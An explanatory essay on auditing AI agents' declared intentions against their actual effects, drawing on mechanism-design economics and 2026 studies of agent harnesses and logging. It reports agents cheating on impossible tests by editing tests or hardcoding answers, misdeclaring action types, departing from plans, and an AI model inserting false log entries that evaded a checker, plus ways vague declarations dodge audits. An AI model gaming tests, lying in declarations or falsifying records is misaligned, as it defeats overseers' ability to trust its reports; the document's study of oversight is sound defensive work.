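# Checking what AI agents say they will do against what their actions do

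## What an agent declares and what can be false in it

An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop. It receives a task, proposes an action such as a shell command or a file edit, sees the result, and proposes the next action. A surrounding program, usually called the harness, carries out the actions. A single command can delete a directory or send a message that nobody can take back, so some developers make the agent state beforehand what an action will do, and sometimes why. For example, in *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) built a harness that will not run a command without such a statement. A person or program can then compare the statement with what changed.

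An agent that gets approval by describing its actions has a reason to describe them favourably. Tax offices, insurers and lenders face the same problem with the people who report to them, and economists have studied for decades how often to check reports, and how much to punish false ones, so that honesty is the reporter's best choice. How far their answers apply to AI agents is unclear, partly because a penalty may not deter a language model.

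The *declaration* is the agent's statement, before acting, of what an action will do. The *realized effect* is what the action actually changed, as far as anyone can observe, and a *mismatch* is any difference between the two. The *principal* is the person or organization that the agent acts for and that sets the rules. The *auditor* compares the declaration with the realized effect, and can be the principal, a third party or a program.

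### The order of events

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to clean up a server that is running out of disk space. The agent looks through the directories and declares: "deletes temporary files only". Under the company's rules a "small effect" declaration like this one gets approval at once. A "large effect" declaration goes to a human reviewer, who may take an hour and may refuse. Events then run in this order:

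1. The agent learns something that the principal does not know, here which directories hold temporary files and which hold customer records.
2. It declares an effect.
3. The principal, or a rule the principal wrote, approves or refuses the action.
4. The agent acts. Unless the harness restricts the command, nothing ties the action to the declaration.
5. The effect appears. A deleted file is gone immediately, but a billing job that needed the file may not fail until the end of the month.
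6. An audit may follow.
7. If the audit finds a mismatch, a penalty may follow.

Some products already sort actions into a fast route and a slow one that requires human approval. In the automatic setting of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the agent can edit files and run commands inside the working directory without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or access the network. Calls to connected tools always need approval if the tool is labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only. These labels come from the tool, not the agent, but whoever writes a label that determines whether a human reviews an action has an incentive to write one that avoids review.

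### Prediction, commitment and purpose

A fuller declaration from the clean-up agent might run: this will delete about 400 files; I will delete nothing outside the temporary directories; I am doing it to free disk space. The number is a prediction, the promise to leave everything else alone is a commitment, and the reason is a purpose. (Economists also use "commitment" for a principal's ability to bind itself in advance to an audit policy, which is a different thing.)

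The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, illustrates the difference between predicting and committing with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains that when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects what is in the basket.

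This matters for penalties, because an agent that is penalized for a mismatch can avoid it by changing either what it says or what it does. If the agent promised to leave the backups alone, the principal wants it to act as it said it would. But if it predicted 400 deletions and finds only 380 temporary files, matching the prediction would mean deleting 20 files that aren't temporary. A rule that punishes every wrong number encourages the agent to do this. Unlike commitments, predictions need a reward for accuracy and a tolerance for honest uncertainty.

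The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future from the intention with which someone acts, or their purpose. The purpose can vary while the act stays the same. For example, one agent might delete a log to free space and another to hide a failed job. The disk would look identical afterwards, and no later audit will find evidence that distinguishes some purposes from others.

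Commitments also imply a claim about the present. In *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, the legal scholars Ayres and Klass (2004) point out that a promise binds the speaker and, in many contexts, also represents that the speaker now intends to perform. That representation can be false even if the speaker never breaks the promise. In their example, Leona has already decided not to buy Donald's land, but she pays for a one-year option on it to keep it from a competitor. She does everything the contract requires, but she has still misled Donald. Similarly, an agent that declares it will delete "temporary files only" while intending to delete the backups has lied, even if it loses its connection before reaching the backups and the effect matches its declaration.

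How much a declaration rules out also matters. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) treats a message as naming a set of possible states of the world. The message is true if the actual state is in the set, and it is the whole truth only if the set contains nothing else. "Deletes files" is true of both the clean-up and wiping the customer database. In the running example, the declaration rules out other actions mainly through the word "only", and an agent trying to avoid a mismatch has a reason to leave that word out.

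### Lie, error and change of plan

Sobel defines a lie, loosely, as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The clean-up agent lies if it knows that its command will also remove the audit logs but declares "temporary files only" to avoid the reviewer. It makes a mistake if it believes its declaration but is wrong about the server. It changes its plan if it meant what it declared, found that deleting the temporary files freed too little space, and went on to delete the old backups. The auditor sees the same missing files in all three cases.

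A sincere declaration can still contain a very large error. In September 2026 a developer described how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had rebuilt a test copy of a working environment under instructions not to touch the original. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's live files. During the clean-up the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, though it was meant to delete only about 7,300 of them. If the agent had first declared "deletes the old test copy only", the declaration would have been sincere but wrong about some 48,000 files. The agent told the developer what had happened as soon as it had finished, which suggests that it did not intend to deceive.

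A declaration can also be impossible to fulfil from the start. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that will not run again until the user writes. With no tools and no information about their own runtime, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made such promises or related false claims in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, did so in 4.4%. Where no tool could do the job, stating the facts of the runtime in the prompt cut the smaller models' failures nearly in half, so a good part of those failures probably came from not knowing these facts. A checker can catch such a promise before the agent acts by comparing it with the list of tools. A more troubling failure for an auditor persisted in every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent had the right tool and promised to act, but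 never called the tool.

Agents often depart from a declared plan when it is long. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three mid-sized open-weight models write a plan, then passed it to an ordinary step-by-step agent loop. On three benchmarks, the agents carried out the declared steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a fourth, which consisted of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. For one model on one set of web tasks, the share fell from 39% for plans with four or five steps to 6% for plans with more than ten. The check allowed extra actions between the declared steps, so it would not have caught an agent that said it would do nothing else and then did.

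Some of those departures may have been sensible reactions to what the agent found. But success on a software repair benchmark rose from 0.36 to 0.44 with executors that enforce the declared structure. The executors also changed things other than how closely the agent followed its plan, so this is only weak evidence that the departures did harm.

Agents' actions match their statements much more often for single decisions. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), two prompted models acted against the decision they had just stated in 0.7% and 1.8% of cases. A program that extracted the decision from free text put the same inconsistency at 26.4% and 22.0%, because the models mention options they go on to reject, and the program often mistook one of these for the decision. An auditor working from free text would therefore have penalized many agents that did what they had decided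 to do. Requiring an explicit decision tag removed almost all of the apparent inconsistency.

General pledges of good behaviour are almost useless for predicting what an agent will do. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), a judge model scored each agent's stated commitment to following the rules from 1 to 5, and every run scored at least 4. Under pressure, the agents then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the assurance was strong in every run, it could not help anyone identify the runs that would go wrong. The result also does not show whether those agents had lied or changed course. Ayres and Klass also allow that a speaker may have no intention either way about the thing promised, which seems apt for language models.

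Courts do not infer fraud from a broken promise alone, because a person who meant to perform may later have changed her mind. An auditor who sees only files usually cannot tell whether an agent lied or changed its plan. Sobel notes that although lying depends on belief, laws that punish it may need an objective standard of truth. Penalizing any mismatch between what an agent declared and what it did applies such a standard. The penalty catches liars without requiring proof of what they believed, but it also catches agents that were honest and mistaken. It also discourages good changes of plan. An agent that discovers halfway through a task that a "temporary" directory holds live data ought to stop, whatever it declared. The obvious fix is to let the agent file a new declaration before it departs from the old one.

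### Six quantities

Whether honesty pays depends on a handful of numbers. The values for the server are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| G | Gain from lying: what a false declaration gets the agent that an honest one would not | Immediate approval of a job that a reviewer might delay or refuse |
| F | Penalty: what the agent loses when found out, beyond the gain itself | A week in which every action needs review |
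| p | Audit rate: the probability that a given declaration is checked | 0.1 |
| d | Detection probability: the probability that an audit of a false declaration finds it false | 0.8, as the auditor compares file names and misses files overwritten in place |
| a | False-alarm rate: the probability that an audit wrongly finds an honest declaration false | 0.02, as other programs delete files at the same time |
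| c | Audit cost: what one audit costs the auditor | Ten minutes of an engineer's time |

With these values, a false declaration has a probability of *pd* = 0.08 of being exposed. The false-alarm rate is much lower, but it applies to far more declarations. If 1,000 of 100,000 declarations are false, audits expose 80 of them and wrongly find 198 honest ones false, so about seven in ten findings of falsehood are mistakes.

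G depends on the principal's own procedures. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But where reviewers approve nearly everything, an agent gains little except time by avoiding them, and review does little to protect the principal. A strict reviewer protects the server better but also gives the agent more reason to lie.

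The *honesty condition* is the inequality among these quantities under which the agent gains at least as much from an honest declaration as from any false one. Economists call an arrangement that satisfies this condition incentive compatible.

### Speech and conduct

The classic theory of such arrangements is *costly state verification*. One party to a contract knows a fact, and the other can learn it only by paying for an audit. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), the fact may be the return on a firm's investment, which the firm sees and its outside investor does not. The two agree beforehand when an audit will take place and who pays what in each case, seeking terms that give the firm no reason to misreport. The audit never errs, so d = 1 and a = 0.

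In that model, the firm reports a return that already exists and came about by chance. The clean-up agent reports on something it has still to do, so it can go wrong in two ways, by declaring what it does not believe or by declaring sincerely and then acting otherwise. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the standard names for these problems. Adverse selection is the difficulty of getting people to share what they privately know, and moral hazard is the difficulty of getting them to act as agreed when nobody can easily watch. A penalty for a mismatch between declaration and action applies to both. An agent inclined to delete the backups can escape the penalty by leaving them alone, or by declaring "large effect" and facing the reviewer.

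The penalty does not make the declared action a good one. Bobadilla and colleagues gave two open-weight models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so agents could pass them only by cheating. The agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. In 44 of the 49, the agent's own stated reason disclosed the cheat; one agent described a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The automatic comparison of declared type with realized effect found a contradiction in only 3 runs, in part because the agents did most of the cheating through editing tools for which the harness, not the agent, supplied the type. Those contradictions proved only that a declared type was false, not that the agent had cheated. In the other disclosed cheats, the agent described its bad behaviour accurately, so someone had to read the description and object. The agents also faced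 no penalty for what they wrote, so their candour is weak evidence of what they would declare if they did face one.

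## How a declaration is recorded and compared with the effect

An agent that can write or revise its declaration after acting can make it match the result. The harness therefore has to collect the declaration before running the action and store it where the agent cannot change it. EPISTEME, the harness that Bobadilla and colleagues built, does this for every shell command.

### From command to finding

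A standard shell tool takes one argument, the command itself. EPISTEME's shell tool also requires a type and a reason. The model picks the type from a fixed list of seven:

- Three are read-only: `collect-info` (looking around), `test-hypothesis` (an experiment to check a belief) and `verify` (rerunning a known check on finished work).
- Four change something: `setup` (preparing the environment), `change-state` (a lasting change that is part of the job), `revert` (undoing an earlier change that proved wrong) and `cleanup` (removing temporary files that the agent itself created).

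The reason is free text of at least 20 characters. If the type is missing or not on the list, or the reason is too short, the harness returns an error and does not run the command. It also logs the refused attempt.

To observe the effect, the harness computes a hash of every file in the agent's working directory before and after the call. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the file's contents change. The harness also keeps the command's full output and the differences between the old and new files. Commands run in a sandbox that confines them to the working directory and cuts off the network, so the hashes will show any lasting change. After the call, the harness writes the declaration and these observations to a journal outside the directory. The agent cannot edit the journal, and the entries survive if someone stops the agent halfway.

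On a live server, a comparison of before and after would also pick up changes that other programs made.

After each call a program compares the declared type with the recorded changes. It can report three grades of finding:

- A *contradiction* proves that the declared type was false. Examples are a read-only command that changed a file, a `revert` that touched a file no earlier `change-state` had changed, and a `cleanup` that deleted a file the agent had not created.
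- A *warning* marks a suspicious call, such as a command declared read-only that contains `rm`, the delete command, or a `change-state` that changed nothing.
- A *protected* finding marks any change to a file on the operator's protected list, such as a test file, whatever type the agent declared.

The text of a command can trigger only a warning because it is weak evidence of the command's effect. Running `rm` on a file that doesn't exist changes nothing, and a Python script can delete a directory without containing any suspicious word.

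The seven types are coarse. Most temporary files on the server belong to other programs, so the clean-up agent could not truthfully declare `cleanup` and would have to declare `change-state`. That declaration would be just as true if the agent deleted the customer records. None of the contradiction rules that Bobadilla and colleagues describe can refute `change-state`, however much the command changes. An agent could therefore avoid contradictions by always declaring `change-state`, though this would produce a warning whenever nothing changed. The loss of the customer records would be flagged only if the operator had put them on the protected list.

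### What the check caught and what the agents disclosed

Bobadilla and colleagues gave their agents impossible programming tasks from ImpossibleBench, a set of 206 such tasks. In half of them, one test expects a wrong value, and in the other half, two tests expect different values for the same input. An honest agent reports the faulty test. An agent can make the tests pass only by tampering with them or tailoring its code to them, and a program can detect both.

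The two models were Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, and each had up to three attempts at every task. Of the 412 runs, 12 ended in server errors or timeouts.

| | Qwen | Mistral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Runs with cheating | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Type contradicted by the effect | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cheat disclosed in the agent's reason | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 5 |

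Qwen mostly changed the tests, while Mistral mostly wrote code fitted to them. In the three runs where the effect contradicted the declared type, the agent edited the test file through the shell while declaring a read-only type or `revert`. It also disclosed the cheat in its reason, so comparing type with effect revealed no additional cheats.

That comparison covered few changes that the agents had declared themselves, because EPISTEME automatically assigns the type `change-state` to file edits. The agents made most of their changes with the file-editing tools, which required them to give only a reason, and they declared 96.3% of their 3,714 shell commands read-only. They chose the type themselves in only 137 of the 2,126 calls that had one of the four changing types.

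Bobadilla and colleagues point out that requiring a type for file edits would extend the check to them. This would probably have caught few of these cheats, because an agent that writes a table of expected answers into its code is making a lasting change as part of the job, so a declaration of `change-state` would be true.

The free-text reasons were much more informative. Two people read them without knowing which model had written them or what the checker had found, and agreed on 46 of the 49 runs before discussing the others. In the five undisclosed cases, the reasons were mostly incomplete. Three described a problem with a test, as in "The test expecting 0 is incorrect", but didn't mention that the agent was changing the test. The other two gave a general reason for changing the code, and in one of these the new code contained hard-coded answers to three test inputs.

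EPISTEME ran in a monitoring mode that records findings without acting on them, so these numbers measure how candid agents are when disclosure has no consequences. If the principal began to penalize disclosed cheating, agents would have a reason to write vaguely, as they did in the five undisclosed cases. The 44 disclosures also cannot be used to estimate the detection probability *d*, because those agents described their cheating truthfully. The false-alarm rate is unknown too, because Bobadilla and colleagues do not report how often the checker found contradictions in the 351 runs without cheating.

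### A draft protocol that compares names

EPISTEME is a research prototype for one kind of agent. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a format that many agent systems could share. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a work in progress rather than a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

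Before each action, the agent declares the name of the action it requests, its goal, the basis of its reasoning, its confidence from 0 to 1, and whether it thinks a human should decide. An enforcing component signs and logs this declaration before checking the action against policy, so the declaration stays on record even if the action is forbidden.

Section 5.5 of the draft describes what Sato calls commitment verification. After each permitted action, the enforcing component compares the action named in the declaration with the name of the action that ran. A difference of even one character counts as a gap. In the version of 10 June 2026, a gap triggers a critical alert and suspends the session until a human resolves it. The check does not identify the cause of a gap, which Sato notes could be a programming error, someone compromising the agent after it made its declaration, or someone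 exploiting the delay before execution.

The check also does not cover effects. If the clean-up agent declares `DeleteTemporaryFiles` and an action of that name runs, the two match whichever files are deleted. The agent itself has little opportunity to cause a mismatch, because it submits the declaration and the request in the same call and must name the same action in both. The mechanism seems better suited to catching faults and tampering between request and execution than to catching an agent that lies about consequences.

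In the 30 June version, Sato adds a partial match for actions from the same family and describes how an agent could abuse it. The agent could repeatedly declare actions close to the ones it takes, until its intentional mismatches are hard to distinguish from the near misses. Sato's remedies are to reject declarations that name a whole family of actions and to raise an alert when partial matches become frequent.

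The draft has three conformance levels, which differ in how hard it is to keep an entry out of the log. At Level 1 the enforcing component can be a library inside the agent's own environment, and Sato calls the resulting guarantee probabilistic. Level 2 puts the component in a separate process and keeps its signing key from the agent, so suppressing an entry would require compromising that process too. At Level 3 the component runs in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders what software it is running. The 10 June version only recommends commitment verification at Level 1, while the 30 June version requires it. No level guarantees that a declaration is true, and Sato titles one passage "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof".

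Sato's companion draft, *The Agent Execution Protocol (AEP) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), comes closer to checking effects. Before the session starts, the agent or its operator lists conditions, each with a field, an operator such as "equals" or "less than", and a value. Nobody can revise the list during the session, and at the end the enforcing component compares it with the final state. The agent can also declare a fallback plan in advance, which lets an auditor distinguish a planned fallback from an unexpected departure. A simple comparison of declaration and effect cannot distinguish the two.

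The state that the enforcing component records must be accurate. *Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) describes an industrial control system that receives a configuration change. The operator gets a confirmation of success, but the service that depends on the change has failed to restart. The draft, which expired in October 2026, proposes a signed receipt for the actual outcome and leaves whoever relies on the receipt to compare that outcome with the expected one. If the system that acted also writes the receipt, the receipt can still be wrong, because the signature only proves who made the claim.

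### A record the agent does not write

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it lists. For example, a log of 400 deletions with no file paths cannot show whether the clean-up agent deleted only temporary files.

Nian and colleagues also want the record to include blocked attempts, retries and approvals. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent retries with modified content, and a human approves the second version. A log that shows only the final email omits these steps. Failed declarations should be recorded too, because an agent might describe one action in several ways until a description is accepted. EPISTEME and Sato's draft both keep the failed attempts.

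Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks auditors to specify four things before reaching a verdict: the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". In Zhao's main example, constructed for teaching, a firm claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, recorded four. The signature can show that the three entries are authentic, but it cannot reveal an email the agent never logged.

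Zhao proves that an auditor who reads only the agent's own log can never properly support such a claim. For example, the March log could list the same three approved emails whether the agent sent only those three or also sent a fourth without approval and left it out. The auditor would see the same log in both cases and have to give the same verdict, so "supported" would be wrong in one of them.

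Any declaration containing the word "only" is partly a claim about what the agent will not do. A single deleted customer record contradicts "deletes temporary files only", but to support the declaration the auditor needs a record that would have shown any other deletion.

Approvals need an independent record too. Zhao distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's chat window from a grant issued by a separate authorization server. The grant names the email's recipient and the attachment's hash. An approval on the server to "delete files" that doesn't name the directories could cover deletions the reviewer never considered.

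Deployed systems rarely keep such a second record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote to the log in all of them. They then made one harness falsify its log in 28 runs, either by leaving out the model's reply or by adding a sentence the model never produced. Each log entry included a hash of the previous one, so that later edits could be detected. The logs from all 28 runs still passed the hash check, because the entries were already false when the harness wrote them.

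Careful readers also had trouble telling altered records from originals. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while another flagged 85% and 42%. Three people read each record, and their majority decision flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between harness and model, and every process started and file changed, in a ledger the harness could not write to. A program then looked for entries that appeared in either the ledger or the harness's own record but not both. In runs where they had fixed every rule beforehand, it reported 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The ledger also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had left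 tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, a fault nobody had planted.

Logging the model's messages would not have been enough. In another experiment, a program changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the harness's ledger of messages, so both received false results. The ledger of processes separately recorded the test command's exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded, and this revealed the false results in all 11 runs where tests had failed.

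A company that runs the harness itself can treat EPISTEME's journal as an independent record. The model writes the declaration but the harness writes the effect, so the model has no control over the evidence. The journal isn't independent for an outside customer or regulator, who must trust the company for both entries.

### Types, text and ranges

The form of the declaration determines how much of it a program can check. The clean-up agent could declare its action in any of these forms:

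| Form | Example | Who can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed type | `change-state` | A program, by looking for changed files | Which files, how many and why |
| Free text | "Remove old temporary files to free disk space" | A person or a language model | Anything the wording leaves vague |
| Numeric range and conditions | 350 to 450 files deleted, none outside the temporary directories | A program, if the record includes file paths | The purpose, and any effect that no condition mentions |

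A longer list of types could carry more information, but some distinctions can't be detected from an action's effects. The same test command is `test-hypothesis` if the agent is trying out a guess and `verify` if it is confirming finished work, and the files look the same afterwards either way.

Free text can convey a purpose, but someone has to read it. Language models can do that cheaply, and in Dai and colleagues' experiments they identified what had gone wrong in 74% to 91% of the main runs. However, they overestimated the share of their evidence that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An AI auditor might therefore understand a stated reason well and still give it too much weight.

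When an agent declares a range, the principal can choose how narrow it must be. "Between 0 and a million files" will always be true, so it gives the principal no information. A narrow range is informative, but an honest agent will sometimes miss it. If a sincere forecast of 350 to 450 files is wrong one time in twenty, a rule that treats every miss as a false declaration has a false-alarm rate of at least 5%.

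A number is also useful only if the auditor compares it with the right thing. In the 30 June version of Sato's draft, the enforcing component warns of overconfidence when more than 40% of the requests for which an agent stated high confidence end in a refusal or a referral to a human. This tests how well the agent predicts approval, which may have little to do with how well it predicts the effects of its actions.

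The forms work best together. The type can determine whether an action takes the fast or the slow approval route, the conditions can limit the action's effects, and a reviewer can read the text to learn the action's purpose.

### What determines d, a and c

The probability *d* that an audit detects a false declaration is the probability that the record contains the effect, multiplied by the probability that the comparison then recognizes the mismatch. If the first is 0.95 and the second is 0.6, *d* is 0.57, and even a perfect record would raise it only to 0.6. In EPISTEME, the sandbox makes the first probability high for changes to files, but the seven types keep the second low for any lie about something more specific than whether files changed.

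The false-alarm rate *a* depends heavily on which differences the rules allow. A harness may legitimately write things that the ledger lacks, such as its own error messages, so Dai and colleagues had to list exemptions for these. With the exemptions they named beforehand, the check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records in one set of runs. After they saw the records and extended the list, it flagged 1. A later test with the rules fixed in advance flagged 0 of 84, which is better evidence but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. All these figures come from checking for altered logs, so they are only a rough guide to how often an audit of declarations would go wrong.

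Reducing false alarms can make lies easier to hide. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules and asked it to insert false entries that the check would miss. Copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked all 35 times, because the check tested only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. A stricter rule, which let each ledger entry support only one entry in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round. But it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from another harness, where the original rule had flagged none.

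The audit cost *c* depends mostly on whether a person has to read anything. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record of it. Dai and colleagues' ledger took up 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked, though 1.08 times would have been enough. Both are tiny compared with ten minutes of an engineer's time. A principal can therefore run the automatic comparison on every action, which makes the audit rate *p* equal to 1 for whatever a program can check. Audits have to be rationed only when someone must read the agent's reason and judge whether the action was acceptable.

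## How large a penalty and how frequent an audit make honesty pay

Suppose the clean-up agent would gain something by deleting a directory of old backups. If it declares the backups, the reviewer refuses and the agent gets nothing. If it declares "deletes temporary files only", it gets immediate approval and gains *G*. An audit exposes the lie with probability *pd*, and the principal then takes back the gain and imposes the penalty *F*. On average, the lie is worth

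(1 − *pd*)*G* − *pdF* = *G* − *pd*(*G* + *F*).

Lying does not pay if this is zero or less. That gives the honesty condition for a single declaration:

*p* ≥ *G* / (*d*(*G* + *F*)).

Suppose *G* is 10 and the penalty *F* is 90, in the same units. If audits never miss a lie (*d* = 1), the principal has to audit 10% of declarations. If audits catch only 80% of lies, the required rate rises to 12.5%. Cutting the penalty to 10 while detection stays at 80% raises the rate to 62.5%. With no penalty, the formula gives 125%, so even auditing every declaration would not be enough, because the agent would keep the gain from one lie in five and lose nothing on the other four.

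Some gains cannot be taken back. For example, restoring the backups does not undo what the agent gained by finishing sooner. The condition is then *pdF* ≥ *G*, and with *F* = 90 and *d* = 0.8 the required audit rate rises from 0.125 to 0.139.

Audits also penalize some honest agents. Suppose an honest agent deletes only the temporary files, and *G* is what deleting the backups would add. If an audit wrongly flags an honest declaration with probability *a*, honesty costs the agent *paF* on average, and the condition becomes

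*p* ≥ *G* / (*dG* + (*d* − *a*)*F*).

With *F* = 90, *d* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.05, the required rate is about 0.13. The change is small because *a* is small. If *a* were as high as *d*, honest and dishonest agents would run the same risk of a penalty, and a larger penalty would not help. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) likewise argue that when courts convict innocent people, they weaken deterrence just as they do when they acquit guilty people, because wrongful convictions reduce what a person gains by obeying the law.

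A principal that has already fixed its audit rate can solve for the penalty instead. Without false alarms, *F* must be at least (1 − *pd*)/*pd* times the gain. At the server's values of *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.8, that is 11.5 times the gain. If a program checks every declaration with the same *d*, the penalty has to be at least a quarter of the gain. But automatic checks may miss most lies, as a check of broad types like EPISTEME's probably would. If *d* is 0.1, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain, even though the program checks every declaration.

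Real penalties can be far too small to make honesty pay at the rate audits happen. Polinsky and Shavell report that in 1995 the US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns and usually charged a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax. Even if an audit always caught a false return, the authority would have to audit 83% of returns for a penalty that small to make honesty pay. They conclude that one would predict substantial tax avoidance.

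*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives almost the same condition for language model agents, adding the cost of writing an explanation. In its experiment, one GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades and another audited 30% of the proposals. When the gain from a successful lie was 1 and the penalty for a detected lie was 2, the condition was not met, even assuming audits caught every lie (0.3 × 3 is less than 1). The shortfall was larger when the gain was 2 and the penalty 1. Yet only 0.2% and 0.4% of approved trades, respectively, broke the rules, and about 20% of audits found a fault in both settings. Raising the penalty to 4, which satisfied the condition, lowered the share of audits that found a fault only to 17%. The condition assumes an agent that pursues its own gain, and GPT-4.1 seems to have responded only weakly to the payoffs.

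### Very large penalties and very rare audits

Since *p* falls as *F* rises, a principal could save nearly all of its audit costs by threatening an enormous penalty. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) makes this argument about criminal law. Becker looks for the policy that minimizes the total of the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the social cost of punishing them. If offenders care only about the average punishment, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences, the harm and the total punishment unchanged, but policing costs less. The policy with the lowest total therefore has a probability of conviction "arbitrarily close to zero" and a punishment large enough to compensate.

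Here is the same trade-off on the server, with *G* = 10, *d* = 0.8, *a* = 0.05 and ten minutes per audit:

| Penalty *F* | Required audit rate *p* | Audit time per 1,000 declarations | Average loss of an honest agent per declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.645 | 108 hours | 0.32 |
| 90 | 0.132 | 22 hours | 0.60 |
| 990 | 0.0133 | 2.2 hours | 0.66 |
| 9,990 | 0.00133 | 13 minutes | 0.67 |

The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of a severe punishment then deters them more than the expected punishment would suggest. If they like risk, a higher chance of conviction deters them more than a proportionally larger punishment, and the best policy usually combines a moderate probability with a moderate punishment. Becker thought the crime statistics of the time fitted the second case.

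Polinsky and Shavell add that people respond to the probability they perceive, which may differ from the true one. At the audit rate in the last row, an agent has about an even chance of making 500 declarations without an audit. An agent that had never been audited would have to rely on what it was told about the threat.

### A limit on what the agent can lose

Polinsky and Shavell treat an offender's wealth as the upper limit on punishment, because a fine cannot exceed it. An agent also has a limited amount to lose, whatever a penalty means for a language model. Suppose the largest penalty the principal can impose is worth 40 to the agent. With *d* = 0.8 and no false alarms, deterring a lie worth 10 requires an audit rate of 0.25, and deterring one worth 50 requires 0.69. No audit rate is enough to deter a lie worth more than 160.

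The principal can use this to decide which actions to approve on the agent's word alone. If the agent could gain more from a false declaration than the available penalty can offset, a reviewer should check the action before the agent takes it.

### When honest agents stop acting

An agent can avoid every penalty by declining the job. Let *V* be the value to the agent of doing the permitted work and declaring it honestly. The agent will take the job only if

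*V* ≥ *paF*.

This is the *participation condition*. The last column of the table above shows the smallest *V* that satisfies it. That value hardly changes after the second row, because the principal audits less often as it raises the penalty. However large *F* becomes, an honest agent's average loss stays below *aG*/(*d* − *a*), which is 0.67 here. But if the principal raises *F* to 990 and keeps auditing at the old rate of *p* = 0.132, honest agents lose 6.6 per declaration on average and will turn down any job worth less than that.

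So false alarms alone do not refute Becker, because Polinsky and Shavell find that the largest possible fine is still best despite errors, as long as people care only about average outcomes. If people dislike risk, the best fine can be much lower, because the innocent usually far outnumber the guilty and all risk being fined by mistake. In the last row of the table, one honest declaration in 15,000 brings a penalty of 9,990. The principal may dislike that risk too, since it loses a useful agent's work when it suspends the agent by mistake.

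Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, show that doubling a penalty can reduce the number of people who obey. In their example, an inspector checks everyone who takes part in an activity and reaches the right verdict three times in four. Of 1,000 people, 100 gain 1.5 from taking part and 900 gain 0.5, while anyone who stays out gets 0. Obeying the rule costs each person a different amount, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a penalty of 1, 275 people obey, 50 break the rule and 675 stay out. With a penalty of 2, 100 obey, 900 stay out and nobody breaks the rule, so a principal that counted only violations would consider the higher penalty a complete success.

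An honest agent can also protect itself by doing less or saying less. Polinsky and Shavell note that people often take more care than the law requires when courts measure care imperfectly. The clean-up agent might delete only the files that no auditor could question and leave the disk nearly full. Or it might declare "changes files on the server", which an audit is unlikely to contradict. If a precise declaration has a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a vague one has none, then with *F* = 90 and *p* = 0.132 the agent loses an average of 0.6 per declaration by being precise. The principal has to offset at least that loss, for instance by sending vague declarations to the slow route.

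Rewarding detail can also backfire. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses models that state how much each factor influenced a decision. If auditors check factors in proportion to their claimed importance, they never check a factor the model leaves out. The model can therefore do better by omitting a factor that mattered than by reporting it truthfully. A change to the rule that removes this incentive lets the model gain by claiming influence for factors that had none.

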